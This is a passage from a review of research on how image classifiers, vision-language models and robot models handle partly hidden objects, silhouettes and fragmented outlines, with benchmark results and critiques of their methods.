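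Image encoders trained to match pictures with captions have the same weakness. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine pretrained encoders on 18 types of vehicle. One encoder lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when broad vertical bars covered 80% of the picture, and 60 points when thin streaks of simulated rain covered the same share. The bars and streaks were the same grey, so texture cannot explain the difference. In another encoder, heavy simulated rain moved most of the influence on the answer from the vehicle to the background.

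In a 2023 thesis, *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu varied the size of the pieces covering each image from large blocks to fine specks. Medium-sized pieces caused the most errors for both people and models. Filling in the covered pixels by computer before classification helped with medium and fine pieces, but with large blocks the invented content misled both people and models.

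### Covering objects during training

The simplest remedy is to cover parts of the training images. At each step, the software picks a region at random, overwrites it and keeps the original label. A network that has relied on a dog's face must learn to use the legs and tail when the face is missing. *Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2022) describes the main versions: Cutout blanks out a square, Hide-and-Seek hides scattered patches, and Random Erasing fills a rectangle with random values. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports clearly better recognition of small photographs with artificially covered areas.

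The gain on real occlusion depends on what covers the training images. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) includes a test on 73 photographs of vehicles with 60% to 80% of the vehicle hidden. VGG-16 identified 63.0% of them after training on uncovered vehicles, 75.3% after training with Cutout's masks, and 80.8% after training with a more varied mixture of pasted objects and patches. Mixup and CutMix made little consistent difference on IRUO, although many researchers had expected them to help with occlusion.

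Gijzen and colleagues' remedy, also called OASIC, makes the test images resemble the masked training images:

1. The system compares each part of the picture with reference photographs of uncovered cars and marks whatever looks unlike a car.
2. It paints the marked areas grey, which removes the distracting texture.
3. It estimates how much of the picture is covered and chooses a network trained with about that much grey.

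This method scored 18.5 points higher than ordinary training on covered images, on a measure that summarises accuracy across all levels of occlusion. It had the advantage that every picture showed a car, so the type of object was known in advance.

Training can also change which mistakes a network makes. Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, trained identical convolutional networks on uncovered images, images covered by plain computer-generated shapes, and images covered by objects cut from photographs. They compared the networks with 30 people on nine kinds of occluder, including bars and mud splashes. Both kinds of covering improved accuracy and raised error consistency with people. Training with photographed objects also made the networks' accuracy vary across the kinds of occluder more as people's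 did, whereas plain shapes made this pattern less human. Replacing the photographed objects' texture with a uniform colour lost part of the benefit, so both their shapes and their textures seem to matter.

### Recognising objects from their parts

An ordinary classifier has no explicit way to set an occluder aside. Part-based, or compositional, models do. The best known are the CompositionalNets of Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, which extends the shorter paper of the same name. They keep the early layers of a convolutional network and replace the final stage. Grouping similar features from the training images produces a dictionary of recurring patterns, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. For each class, the model learns several templates, roughly one for each viewpoint, of which patterns to expect where.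 It then scores each template against a new picture:

score = sum over all positions of max(fit to the object, fit to an occluder)

Suppose a tree hides the front wheel of a bus. At that position, the features fit the bus template badly but fit the general model of occluders fairly well. The recognition model scores each position by the better fit, so the missing wheel lowers the bus's total only slightly. Explaining away is therefore built into the model, since the tree accounts for the missing wheel. The template with the highest total determines the label, and the positions where the occluder fitted better show where the tree is.

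The method worked well on vehicles. When pasted objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle, a ResNeXt network scored 55.9% and its compositional version scored 83.3%, although neither had trained on covered images. On the 73 photographs of real occlusion, they scored 73.9% and 91.8%. But after both had trained with pasted occluders, the ResNeXt network scored 89.0% on those photographs and the compositional version still scored 91.8%, a difference of two photographs.

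The advantage also shrank when the objects were more varied. Kortylewski and colleagues compared a CompositionalNet with a ResNeXt trained using Cutout on ImageNet objects that were 60% to 80% hidden. The CompositionalNet led by 29.1% to 20.7% with 25 classes, but by only 16.0% to 10.5% with 100. On IRUO, a CompositionalNet came last even on uncovered images, which Kassaw and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of scenes and objects. Animals may be a particular problem, because a fixed template suits a bus better than a cat, which can curl up or stretch. Kortylewski and colleagues also say the method needs to model animals better.

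The arrangement of parts carries useful information. Zhu and colleagues built a different part-based model, in which small features vote for parts and parts vote for objects according to their positions. It identified 67.0% of the heavily covered vehicles, more than any of the ordinary networks. When they recorded only which parts were present and not their positions, accuracy fell to 58.9%.

### Processing that continues over time

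Tsotsos, one of the researchers behind the elephant experiment, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that people may solve the problem partly by taking longer over it. A person who finds a scene confusing can look again, but most networks are feedforward, meaning information passes through the layers once, in one direction. In a recurrent network, some of a layer's output returns as input, so processing can continue for many steps.

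Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues studied how people recognise partly visible objects in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017; published in PNAS in 2018). They briefly showed people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles with only scattered parts visible. People chose the right category 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing. When a noise pattern replaced the picture after a fraction of a second, accuracy fell sharply for partial objects, but for whole objects it fell only at the shortest exposure. Electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy also recorded later responses to partial objects than to whole ones. Both findings suggest that recognising partial objects requires extra processing, which the noise interrupts.

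To show how the extra processing might work, they added a memory called a Hopfield network to AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. This is the add-on that Zhu and colleagues later tested. It works on the 4,096 activity values near the top of AlexNet, which form a pattern for each picture, and repeats one calculation:

h(t) = f(W × h(t − 1))

Here h(t) is the pattern after step t, W is a fixed table of connection strengths, and f keeps each value within limits. The researchers set W so that the patterns for whole objects would stay the same from step to step. A partly visible chair produces a damaged pattern. Each step uses the intact values to correct the others until the pattern settles, ideally on the one for a whole chair. After 256 steps, the network named about 58% of the partial objects correctly, significantly more than AlexNet alone. When the researchers fed it the noise pattern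 after two steps, its accuracy fell to 37%, similar to the effect of the noise on people. However, the memory already contained the whole versions of the test objects, so the experiment shows that such a process can work but does not show that it can handle objects it has never stored.

Tang and colleagues acknowledged that a feedforward network with enough layers could perform the same steps. Kang, Midler and colleagues tested this in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) by training 23 network designs on pictures of two overlapping items of clothing, with 50% to 75% of the rear item hidden. Recurrent networks beat feedforward ones with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. The total number of processing steps mattered most, whether they came from extra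 layers or from repeated use of the same ones.

Recurrent networks recognised the rear item better if they had to name the front one first, but naming the rear item first did not help them recognise the front one, which was fully visible. Feedforward networks also did better when they named the front item at an earlier layer. Similarly, in a related experiment, people identified the rear item 76.5% of the time when they had just seen the front item on its own, compared with 72.5% after seeing an unrelated item. These results suggest that identifying the occluder helps a viewer account for what is missing, and that recurrence is a convenient way to do this but not the only one.

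### Transformers and newer training methods

Self-attention gives transformers another way to limit an occluder's influence. Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of each picture at random and compared each network's final representation with the one it produced for the complete picture. The correlation was 0.77 for one transformer and 0.13 for ResNet-50. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a transformer and a convolutional network that were equally accurate on uncovered vehicles. Averaged over all amounts of simulated snow, the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38%. When a single solid edge moved across the picture instead, the two networks kept almost equal shares of their accuracy.

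On IRUO, by contrast, the transformers led mostly because they were more accurate in general. Accuracy fell at roughly the same rate for all the networks as occlusion increased, so the networks that were best on uncovered objects were usually best on covered ones. The attention mechanism may not be essential for handling occlusion either. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about a quarter of each of 80 objects with horizontal lines that were black or matched the colour of the object or the background. Transformers handled the colour-matched lines far better than standard convolutional networks such as ResNet. But ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design with some features taken from transformers, was about as robust as the transformers.

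The standard convolutional networks did significantly better with camouflaged lines than with black ones, while the transformers and newer convolutional networks did about equally well with both. Older tests often used black bars, so they may have exaggerated how badly ordinary occlusion affects the older networks.

Larger models and better training have also helped. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models with 27 people on pictures behind circular masks that left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Several models beat people, although people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Most of these models were encoders trained on images paired with text. They had been made into image classifiers before the test and did not answer in words. The researchers suggest that language helps such models infer hidden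 parts. The amount of training data may matter more, because a model trained on more than 100 million images without text also beat people.

The models still made different mistakes from people. People, and to some extent the models trained with text, confused dogs with bears or trucks with cars. Many of the models trained on images alone kept answering "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the masks were round. Even the two models with the most human-like confusions agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other.

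Adapting a model to a particular task can reduce the share of its accuracy that survives when objects are partly covered, even if it recognises those objects no less accurately than before. Van Woerden and colleagues kept an encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on their vehicles, which raised accuracy on uncovered images from 55.6% to 88.0%. The share of that accuracy that survived simulated snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow that rose slightly, from about 30% to 32%. After the adaptation, the model's accuracy on clear images was a much poorer guide to its accuracy in snow.

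Heavy occlusion also remains a problem for current models that act on what they recognise. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. Most existing models succeeded much less often when the object they had to handle was heavily rather than lightly hidden, and several failed almost completely when the place they had to put it was heavily hidden.

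## Working out what the hidden part is like

An image classifier only has to name the covered object. A robot reaching for a mug behind a cereal box must also detect that the box covers part of the mug, and estimate how much it covers and where the handle is. A correct label doesn't guarantee that a system can do this, because a network that has learned to output "mug" from a rim alone may do so whether the rest is hidden, broken off or outside the photograph. Researchers have begun to test vision-language models on these tasks.

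### O-Bench

Liu and colleagues built O-Bench, released in August 2025, from images whose hidden parts are known. They started with photographs of uncovered objects. GPT-4o suggested an object that could plausibly appear in each scene, and an image generator produced it on a transparent background. Software pasted the new object into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result. People then cut 40,000 candidates down to 1,365, discarding any in which the covered object was unrecognisable.

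The 4,588 questions belong to five tasks:

- Relationship: whether one named object covers another, such as a sailboat in front of a modern building.
- Presence: whether anything covers an object, such as a bottle, with no hint about what the occluder might be.
- Description: which of four descriptions fits the complete object. For a partly covered wheelchair sign, the options differ in whether the wheelchair is a circle or a semicircle and whether the seated figure is rounded or angular.
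- Reasoning: a question that requires both the completed object and its context, such as how many tyres a truck has (12).
- Occlusion rate: which of four ranges contains the covered share of an object, such as 10% to 15% for a van with graffiti.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the 22 models.

| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 50.0% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
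| Presence | 50.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Description | 25.0% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Reasoning | 25.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| Occlusion rate | 25.0% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of the five | 35.0% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.0% on the last three tasks, which are harder, and people averaged 84.8%. Corrected for guessing, these averages fall to 33% and 80%. No model did much better than chance at estimating the occlusion rate.

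Many models also scored close to 50% on the presence task, mainly because they tended to answer "no". Most of the open models recognised fewer than half of the covered objects as covered. Of their errors in estimating the occlusion rate, 61% were underestimates. Liu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, in which the models miss real occlusions to avoid reporting false ones. But the models would make the same errors if they mistook the visible part for the whole object, and the scores can't show which explanation is right.

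The models' average accuracy on the description task fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least 40% was hidden. Only one of the 22 models chose the right description for the wheelchair sign, which was 44% hidden.

Larger models did better only up to a point. InternVL3 improved from 46.0% overall with 14 billion parameters to 51.2% with 38 billion, but the 38-billion version also had a much larger image encoder. With 78 billion parameters it scored 51.0%. Qwen2.5-VL likewise stopped improving between 32 and 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suspect that the image encoders had become the limiting factor.

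Reasoning step by step before answering raised scores by about five percentage points for each of the three models in which the researchers could turn it off. The choice of model mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.5% without this reasoning, higher than Claude 4 Opus (51.2%) or Doubao-Seed-1.6 (48.5%) with it.

The human baseline comes from three volunteers, who each answered 500 questions that the others didn't see, so how much they would have agreed is unknown. The average is therefore rough, but an error of a few points would be small compared with the 27-point gap. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because all 22 date from August 2025 or earlier.

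### Newer models and objects behind other objects

In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, on pictures of cluttered rooms. They asked three kinds of question about occlusion: what would come into view if a certain object were removed, which objects would have to be removed to reveal another, and what would show through an object if it were transparent. Gemini 3.1 answered about 44% of each kind correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 24%. The weakest model scored between 6% and 15%.

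The same models scored 53% to 97% on puzzles that asked them to swap visible objects into a given order without collisions. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models can work from a list of the objects in a scene but do not adequately represent its depth.

The grading probably accounts for part of the gap. A list of revealed objects counted as correct only if it named every object and invented none, so naming two of three scored zero, whereas many of the puzzles needed only one correct swap. The pictures also came from an image generator, so there was no real scene to check, and the answer key depends on what trained annotators inferred from the visible edges. Another benchmark, *VB* (2026), directly tests the difference between knowing that a mug is behind some plates and seeing it.

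Maheshwari and colleagues also looked for the stage at which one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, loses the information. They took 163 questions it had failed, disrupted its processing of the relevant parts of the picture, and then restored the undisturbed activity at one stage at a time. Restoration worked inside the image encoder and at the first layer of the language model, but failed at the merger between them, which compresses groups of image tokens into fewer. This suggests that the encoder captures the spatial layout and the compression makes it hard to use. Nobody has yet shown that larger models behave the same way, but if they do, a bigger encoder alone would not fix the problem, contrary to what the O-Bench results might suggest.

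Training for robotics did not remove the weakness either. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a relative of Gemini 3.1 with extra training in spatial reasoning, correctly answered 14% of 200 questions on occlusion and reflections. Gemini 3.1 had got all 200 wrong, so the figure understates how the robotics model would do on the whole test.

### Counting objects behind a cover

When objects form a regular pattern, a viewer can work out the hidden ones almost exactly. In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) used 924 photographs of patterned objects, such as rows of bottle caps, and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares. They covered part of each image with a black box, told the models to assume the pattern continued behind it, and asked for the total number of objects. They used the same images without the box as controls.

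The score is an error, so lower is better:

error = |answer − true number| / (answer + true number)

In one photograph of 20 bread rolls, GPT-4o inferred a four-by-four grid and answered 16. Its error was 4/36, or 11%, because the measure divides the difference between the two counts by their sum. This gives a lower figure than an ordinary percentage error, which would be 20% here. A reply without a clear number counted as an error of 100%.

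| Observer | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, covered | Drawings, uncovered | Drawings, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| People | – | 3.8% | – | 0.9% |

The human scores come from three undergraduates who saw 100 covered images of each kind. The models are from 2024 and well behind current ones.

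Every model counted less accurately when a box covered some of the objects, but most of the error came from difficulties they also had without the box. On photographs, the four models' average error was 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it. CountGD, a program that counts only visible objects, had a lower error than all four models on covered photographs. It missed the hidden objects, but this caused less error than the other models' miscounting of the visible ones.

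The models usually recognised the pattern. With three shapes to choose from, they named the right one for 80% of the uncovered drawings and 69% of the covered ones. They had more trouble turning the picture into positions and numbers. When Pothiraj and colleagues supplied the coordinates of the visible objects as text, the average error of three models on covered photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. The models still had to infer the hidden objects, but they could do it partly by arithmetic. When the text also included the coordinates of the hidden objects, the models only had to count the list, and their average error fell to 10.0%, with GPT-4o's at 2.9%.

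### Blurred edges as a clue to depth

To infer a hidden part, a system must first know which of two objects is in front. Photographs often contain a clue in the edge between them. If a camera focuses on a road sign, a leaf near the lens is blurred, and so is the border where it crosses the sign. If the camera focuses on the leaf, the sign is blurred but the border is sharp. The border belongs to the nearer surface, so it has the same blur as that surface. This makes it possible to tell which surface is nearer, which can't be done just by comparing how sharp the two surfaces look. According to *Blur and the perception of depth at occlusions* (Zannoli, Love and colleagues, 2016), the sharper surface is farther away when the border is blurred, and the blurrier surface is farther away when the border is sharp.

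Herrington and Swift (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that vision-language models are systematically biased towards treating the sharper object as the nearer one. Blurring the edge of the object in front could make them misjudge depth. The researchers think the likely cause is a verbal rule of thumb, "sharp edge means closer", which overrides what the image shows. The rule is often right, because photographers usually focus on a subject in front of a blurred background.

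In the project's code, ANU Cybernetics' *vlm-perception*, each picture contains two overlapping circles, one crisp and one blurred, and the model must say which is in front. The crisp circle is in front in half of the pictures, so a model that always chooses it scores 50%. In a second set, the blur varies from none (the control) to strong. The code tests models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 families on several versions of the question, including one with instructions to reason step by step about which circle's edge continues through the overlap.

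The code also uses a language model to check the written reasoning for signs of the rule of thumb. Such signs would support the explanation, but a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

Herrington and Swift describe edge blur as a cue that people use effortlessly, but how well people use it depends on how the scene is displayed. In Zannoli and colleagues' experiments, people judged depth order poorly when they viewed the scene on a single flat display with blur added by software. They did much better when the display placed surfaces at different focal distances, so that their own eyes produced the blur. According to *Vagueness and volume*, a contour must be quite strongly blurred before people see the sharper region as the background.

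People could also answer from the outlines alone, without using blur, because the front circle's outline continues through the overlap while the rear circle's stops. A fair human baseline would therefore use the same circles on an ordinary screen, and would show how much of the models' difficulty people share.

### Painting in the hidden part

Other systems produce a picture of the complete object instead of a verbal answer. Most use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture emerges. In this task, called inpainting, the system marks a region of the image as missing, and the generator fills only that region, guided by the surrounding pixels and a text description. One method, pix2gestalt, trains the generator further on artificially covered objects. Several others use an existing generator unchanged.

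The difficulty is deciding what to mark. If a van hides the back wheel of a bicycle, the wheel's exact position behind the van is unknown. Marking the whole van leaves a space much larger than the wheel, and the generator may fill the rest with unrelated objects. A label such as "bicycle" also gives little information about the hidden part. The label "person", for example, does not indicate whether a half-covered person is sitting or standing.

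Yun and Yang (2026), in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, use language models to supply both kinds of guidance:

1. Software outlines everything in the picture and works out which things are in front of the bicycle.
2. A small vision-language model judges whether much of the bicycle is missing. If little is, the system slightly enlarges the box around the visible part and goes straight to the painting.
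3. Otherwise GPT-4o estimates the size of the whole bicycle by drawing three boxes around it, from tight to generous. The region to fill is the part of the van that lies inside the box.
4. GPT-4o describes the hidden part in words. It sees the picture with the van masked out, because otherwise its description tends to include the occluder and the generator then paints that too.
5. The generator fills the region, starting with the tightest box. If the painted bicycle touches the edge of the box, the system assumes that the box has cut it off and tries the next size.

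Yun and Yang scored each completed object by comparing its outline with a reference outline. They divided the area inside both outlines by the area inside either, so a perfect match scores 100%. On COCO-A, a collection of everyday photographs, their method scored 92.4% for lightly covered objects and 75.1% for heavily covered ones. Across three collections, it beat the best earlier method on heavily covered objects by 3 to 10 points. The score doesn't measure whether the colours, text or details inside the outline are right. Yun and Yang acknowledge that more than one outline may be valid for the same hidden part.

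A hidden part may have several reasonable completions. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion*, give the example of a cat partly behind a sofa, which could be sleeping, sitting up or stretching. Running an ordinary generator several times mostly produces small variations in appearance. Their system instead has a language model write several different descriptions of the hidden part and assign them weights that add up to 1. It can paint all the versions or only the one with the highest weight. The weights resemble the probabilities in Bayes' rule, but they are only the language model's estimates, so a weight of 0.6 for "sleeping" does not mean that such cats are asleep 60% of the time.

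This ambiguity makes the pictures hard to grade. Most real photographs come with no view of the hidden part to compare against, so common measures often check only whether the visible part has stayed the same. Fan and colleagues point out that a system can then score well by leaving the object incomplete. They propose having a language model judge whether the object is complete and consistent with the visible part, and report that its scores agree well with human judgements. This is a better test of plausibility, but an inaccurate picture can still pass, such as one that shows a cat asleep when the real cat was sitting up.

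A plausible completion can be false because the generator receives no information from behind the occluder and fills the gap with what its training makes likely. If leaves cover the 8 on a speed-limit sign, for example, it may paint a clear 3. The completed image is then more dangerous than the original, because a system that reads it later has no sign that the digit was a guess.

*CAPTURE* measured how much filling in the hidden part of an image helps models answer a question about it. An image generator filled in the region behind the black box, and the models then counted the objects in the completed photograph. Their average error fell only from 25.7% to 23.2%, and GPT-4o's error rose slightly. The generator sometimes failed to continue the pattern of objects.

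Video can provide information that a single photograph lacks, because a part hidden in one frame may be visible in another. *REVEAL* (2026) extends completion to video and uses both movement and language to guide it. According to the paper, earlier video methods struggle with severely covered objects and with keeping the completed part consistent over longer sequences.

### Robots and imagined viewpoints

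A robot that guesses wrong about the hidden part of an object may fail to grasp it. *LIBERO-Occ* measures this in simulation, on tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. The benchmark places an extra object between the main camera and something the robot needs to see. Software then replays a successful demonstration in the altered scene and keeps the task only if the demonstration still works, so all 2,000 tasks can be completed with the right movements.

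Five existing robot models succeeded on 88% to 96% of the original tasks and on 41% to 57% of the covered ones. The result depended strongly on which object was out of view:

| What the added object covers | Number of tasks | Success of five existing models | Success with an imagined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 900 | 29–48% | 55% |
| The place to put it | 750 | 67–82% | 91% |
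| Both | 350 | 10–28% | 35% |

A robot must locate an object precisely to grasp it but can often put it down a few centimetres off. That may explain why covering the destination did less harm on average than covering the object, although several models failed in one group of tasks when the destination was heavily covered. In that group, "heavy" means more than 82% of the object or place is hidden, whereas O-Bench uses the term for anything from 40% up.

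A second camera on the robot's wrist can often see past the obstacle. Using it raised the models' success by 2 to 8 points on the original tasks and by 22 to 46 points on the covered ones. Many robots have no such camera, so the researchers trained a model to generate the wrist camera's view from the main camera's picture. The model then chooses the robot's movements using both the real picture and the generated one.

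This model succeeded on 65.1% of the covered tasks, compared with 57.1% for UniVLA, the best existing model and the one it builds on. With the real wrist view, it succeeded on 74.0%, so the generated view recovered nearly half of the difference between having no second view and having a real one. In a smaller test, UniVLA's success rose from 55% to 62% when the researchers gave it the generated pictures without retraining it, so the pictures were evidently useful apart from any benefit of the extra training.

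The imagined view, like a painted-in digit, contains no new information about what is behind the obstacle, so the gain must come from better use of the main picture and of expectations learned in training. Those expectations were unusually reliable here because each group of tasks has only ten basic scenarios, and the starting positions of the objects vary only slightly within each one. A bowl behind a box is therefore usually close to where it was in training. In a real kitchen, its position could vary much more. The researchers also warn that the imagined view may be wrong when the main camera captures very little.

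## Recognising objects from silhouettes, fragments and other poor images

A silhouette of a bear shows its whole outline but no fur, eyes or colour, and most people can still name the animal. Convolutional networks of the 2010s often failed on silhouettes because they relied heavily on texture, which silhouettes lack. Vision-language models from 2025 name simple silhouettes easily, but they fail other tests of shape that healthy adults pass.

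### Local features and global shape

A local feature is anything a viewer can detect within a small area of a picture, such as a patch of fur, a short edge or the curve of an ear. Global shape is the arrangement of the parts across the whole object. A stick figure has hardly any of a person's local features, but viewers can still recognise it because its head, body and limbs are in the right places. Cutting a photograph of a bear into small squares and shuffling them preserves nearly all the local features but destroys the global shape.

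In an ordinary photograph the two go together. Bear-shaped things nearly always have fur, so a viewer who checks only the fur and a viewer who checks only the shape will usually give the same answer. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one kind of evidence and leaving the other:

| Altered image | Texture | Small details of the outline | Global shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black silhouette | Removed | Kept | Kept |
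| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | Replaced | Kept | Kept |
| Silhouette with its parts rearranged | Removed | Mostly kept | Destroyed |
| Silhouette with an altered edge | Removed | Changed | Kept |
| Patch of fur or other surface | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Outline broken into fragments | Removed | Partly kept | Kept, but the viewer must join the pieces |

A silhouette keeps the small details of an object's outline as well as its overall form, so recognising one does not establish that a network relies on that form. A network that labels a silhouette "bear" may have used the arrangement of head, back and legs, or only the curves of an ear and a paw.

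The distinction between small details and overall form can be made exact. Imagine a point that travels once around the outline at a steady speed. Its position at each moment is a pair of coordinates, which a single complex number z can represent. Since the journey ends where it began, z is a sum of repeating components:

z(s) = sum over k of c(k) × e^(2πiks)

Here s is the fraction of the lap completed, and k is the number of turns a component makes in one lap, negative for turns in the other direction. The size of c(k), or amplitude, sets the component's strength, and its angle, or phase, sets the component's alignment with the others. Components with few turns give the bear its general proportions, and those with many turns add the ears and claws. Low-pass filtering removes the components with many turns, leaving a smooth, rounded bear.

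Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, asked 68 people to sort animal silhouettes filtered in this way into nine categories. They started from the observation that people are much more sensitive than networks to the components with few turns, and wanted to learn how much that difference depends on amplitude and how much on phase.

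### The early silhouette experiments

The best-known early evidence came from pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes examples by Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues: a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always answered "cat", "bear" and "aeroplane", while four image classifiers tended to label the pictures "elephant", "can" and "clock".

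Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran a similar test on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only five. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 labels. A random ranking would put it at about 500th, so the outline had some influence on the network, but usually too little to determine its first choice.

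Shape seemed to matter more than texture for artefacts and other rigid objects, while texture seemed to matter more for animals. This makes sense if a network learns whatever distinguishes its training categories, since a zebra's outline changes when it lies down but its stripes stay the same. But accuracy was much lower without the usual surface, even for artefacts.

Removing texture did not solve the problem. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a 2023 paper that reviews these experiments, reports that the networks did poorly on silhouettes of animals and on glass ornaments that people recognised readily, and could not classify outline drawings at all. It also cites earlier work by Kubilius and colleagues in which networks identified about 40% of silhouettes, so the networks were not wholly insensitive to contours.

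Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks had recognised some silhouettes from short stretches of the edge. To test this, they made two altered versions of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but preserved many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other version, they changed the local contour and kept the global shape. People had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

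Rearranging the pictures and altering their edges each made recognition worse for one group, either people or networks, and had little effect on the other, so the two must have been using different information. This is stronger evidence than a low score on silhouettes, which could mean only that silhouettes are hard for networks. If the rearranged pictures had simply been harder than the altered edges, both people and networks would have done worse on them.

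Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had no access to global shape, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Changing an edge removes familiar local features and also introduces new ones, which could mislead a network much as leaves in front of a car do. A network with some weak sensitivity to global shape might therefore still give the wrong label. The experiment also started from silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which favoured pictures in which local features were sufficient. The results clearly show that these networks relied on local features, but they are weaker evidence about what other networks could learn.

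### More than 200 networks in 2026

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 tested a much wider range of networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine compared people with more than 200 deep neural networks that differed in design and training, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The test used 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories.

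The researchers used different kinds of image to separate outline from internal detail. Black silhouettes kept the outline but had no internal detail. Isolated patterns, such as fur, kept the texture but had no recognisable contour. Other images were filled with many small objects side by side, which preserved internal details but destroyed the typical outline. Comparing results across these conditions is more informative than an overall score, in which good results on texture can offset poor results on silhouettes.

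None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. These findings are separate, because a network could match people on silhouettes and still fail to reproduce their pattern, for instance by recognising fur better than people do. The newspaper gives no accuracy figures, so its report doesn't show how large the difference was.

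The fixed list of labels probably caused some of the errors. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* reports that AI sometimes mistook altered images for crossword puzzles, as ResNet-50 did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a classifier that must choose from that list may assign it to almost any pattern of sharp black and white shapes.

The broad comparison answers one objection to the 2018 experiments, that the few old networks they tested might be unusual. It doesn't show that every current system has the same weakness, because a vision-language model that answers questions differs in both training and task from a network that sorts pictures into 48 categories.

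### Joining the fragments of an outline

Unlike a complete silhouette, a broken outline requires the viewer to work out which pieces belong together, usually by noticing that one piece points towards the next along a smooth path. This step, called contour integration, resembles the continuation of edges behind an occluder, except that the picture shows no cause for the gaps.

In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of objects from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels. The researchers converted each picture into black-and-white fragments of two kinds. Some were short line segments, which show the direction of the outline at that point. Others were spots with no direction, resembling phosphenes, the spots of light that people can see without any light entering the eye. A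 viewer can link line segments by their alignment but must link spots by position alone.

People first saw a highly fragmented outline of an object, then progressively more complete ones until they could choose the right category. Their accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as the outlines became more complete. Guessing among the 12 categories would give 8.3%, so the range corrected for guessing is about 13% to 78%. Most networks scored only slightly above chance at every level of fragmentation, so more complete outlines made little difference to them.

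People and networks both scored perfectly on the original colour photographs, so the networks had learned the categories. Some networks had trouble with the complete contours and others coped, but all 1,038 scored far below people on the fragments. A good score on complete line drawings therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can combine fragments of a drawing.

People did significantly better with line segments than with spots, and so did some of the networks. This advantage is a sign of contour integration, because the segments, unlike the spots, show direction. Herzog and colleagues found human-like integration only at coarse scales, and it seemed unrelated to how well a network recognised objects in general. They conclude that a system can recognise objects without integrating contours, and ask whether contour recognition and object recognition might be separate processes in people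 too.

The procedure may have favoured people a little. Someone who has studied a sparse version of a shovel may carry a guess forward to the next version, which a classifier that handles each picture separately can't do. But this could hardly explain why most networks stayed near chance even when much of the outline was present. Lack of practice is a more serious alternative explanation, since people have years of experience with cartoons, diagrams and dotted lines that a network trained mainly on photographs lacks.

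### Testing vision-language models like patients

Neuropsychologists use batteries of short tests to find out which visual abilities a stroke or other injury has damaged. A patient might name drawings in one test and judge whether two lines are equally long in another. Neuropsychologists use scores from healthy adults to establish what is normal. A patient may pass one test and fail the other, which a single overall score would hide.

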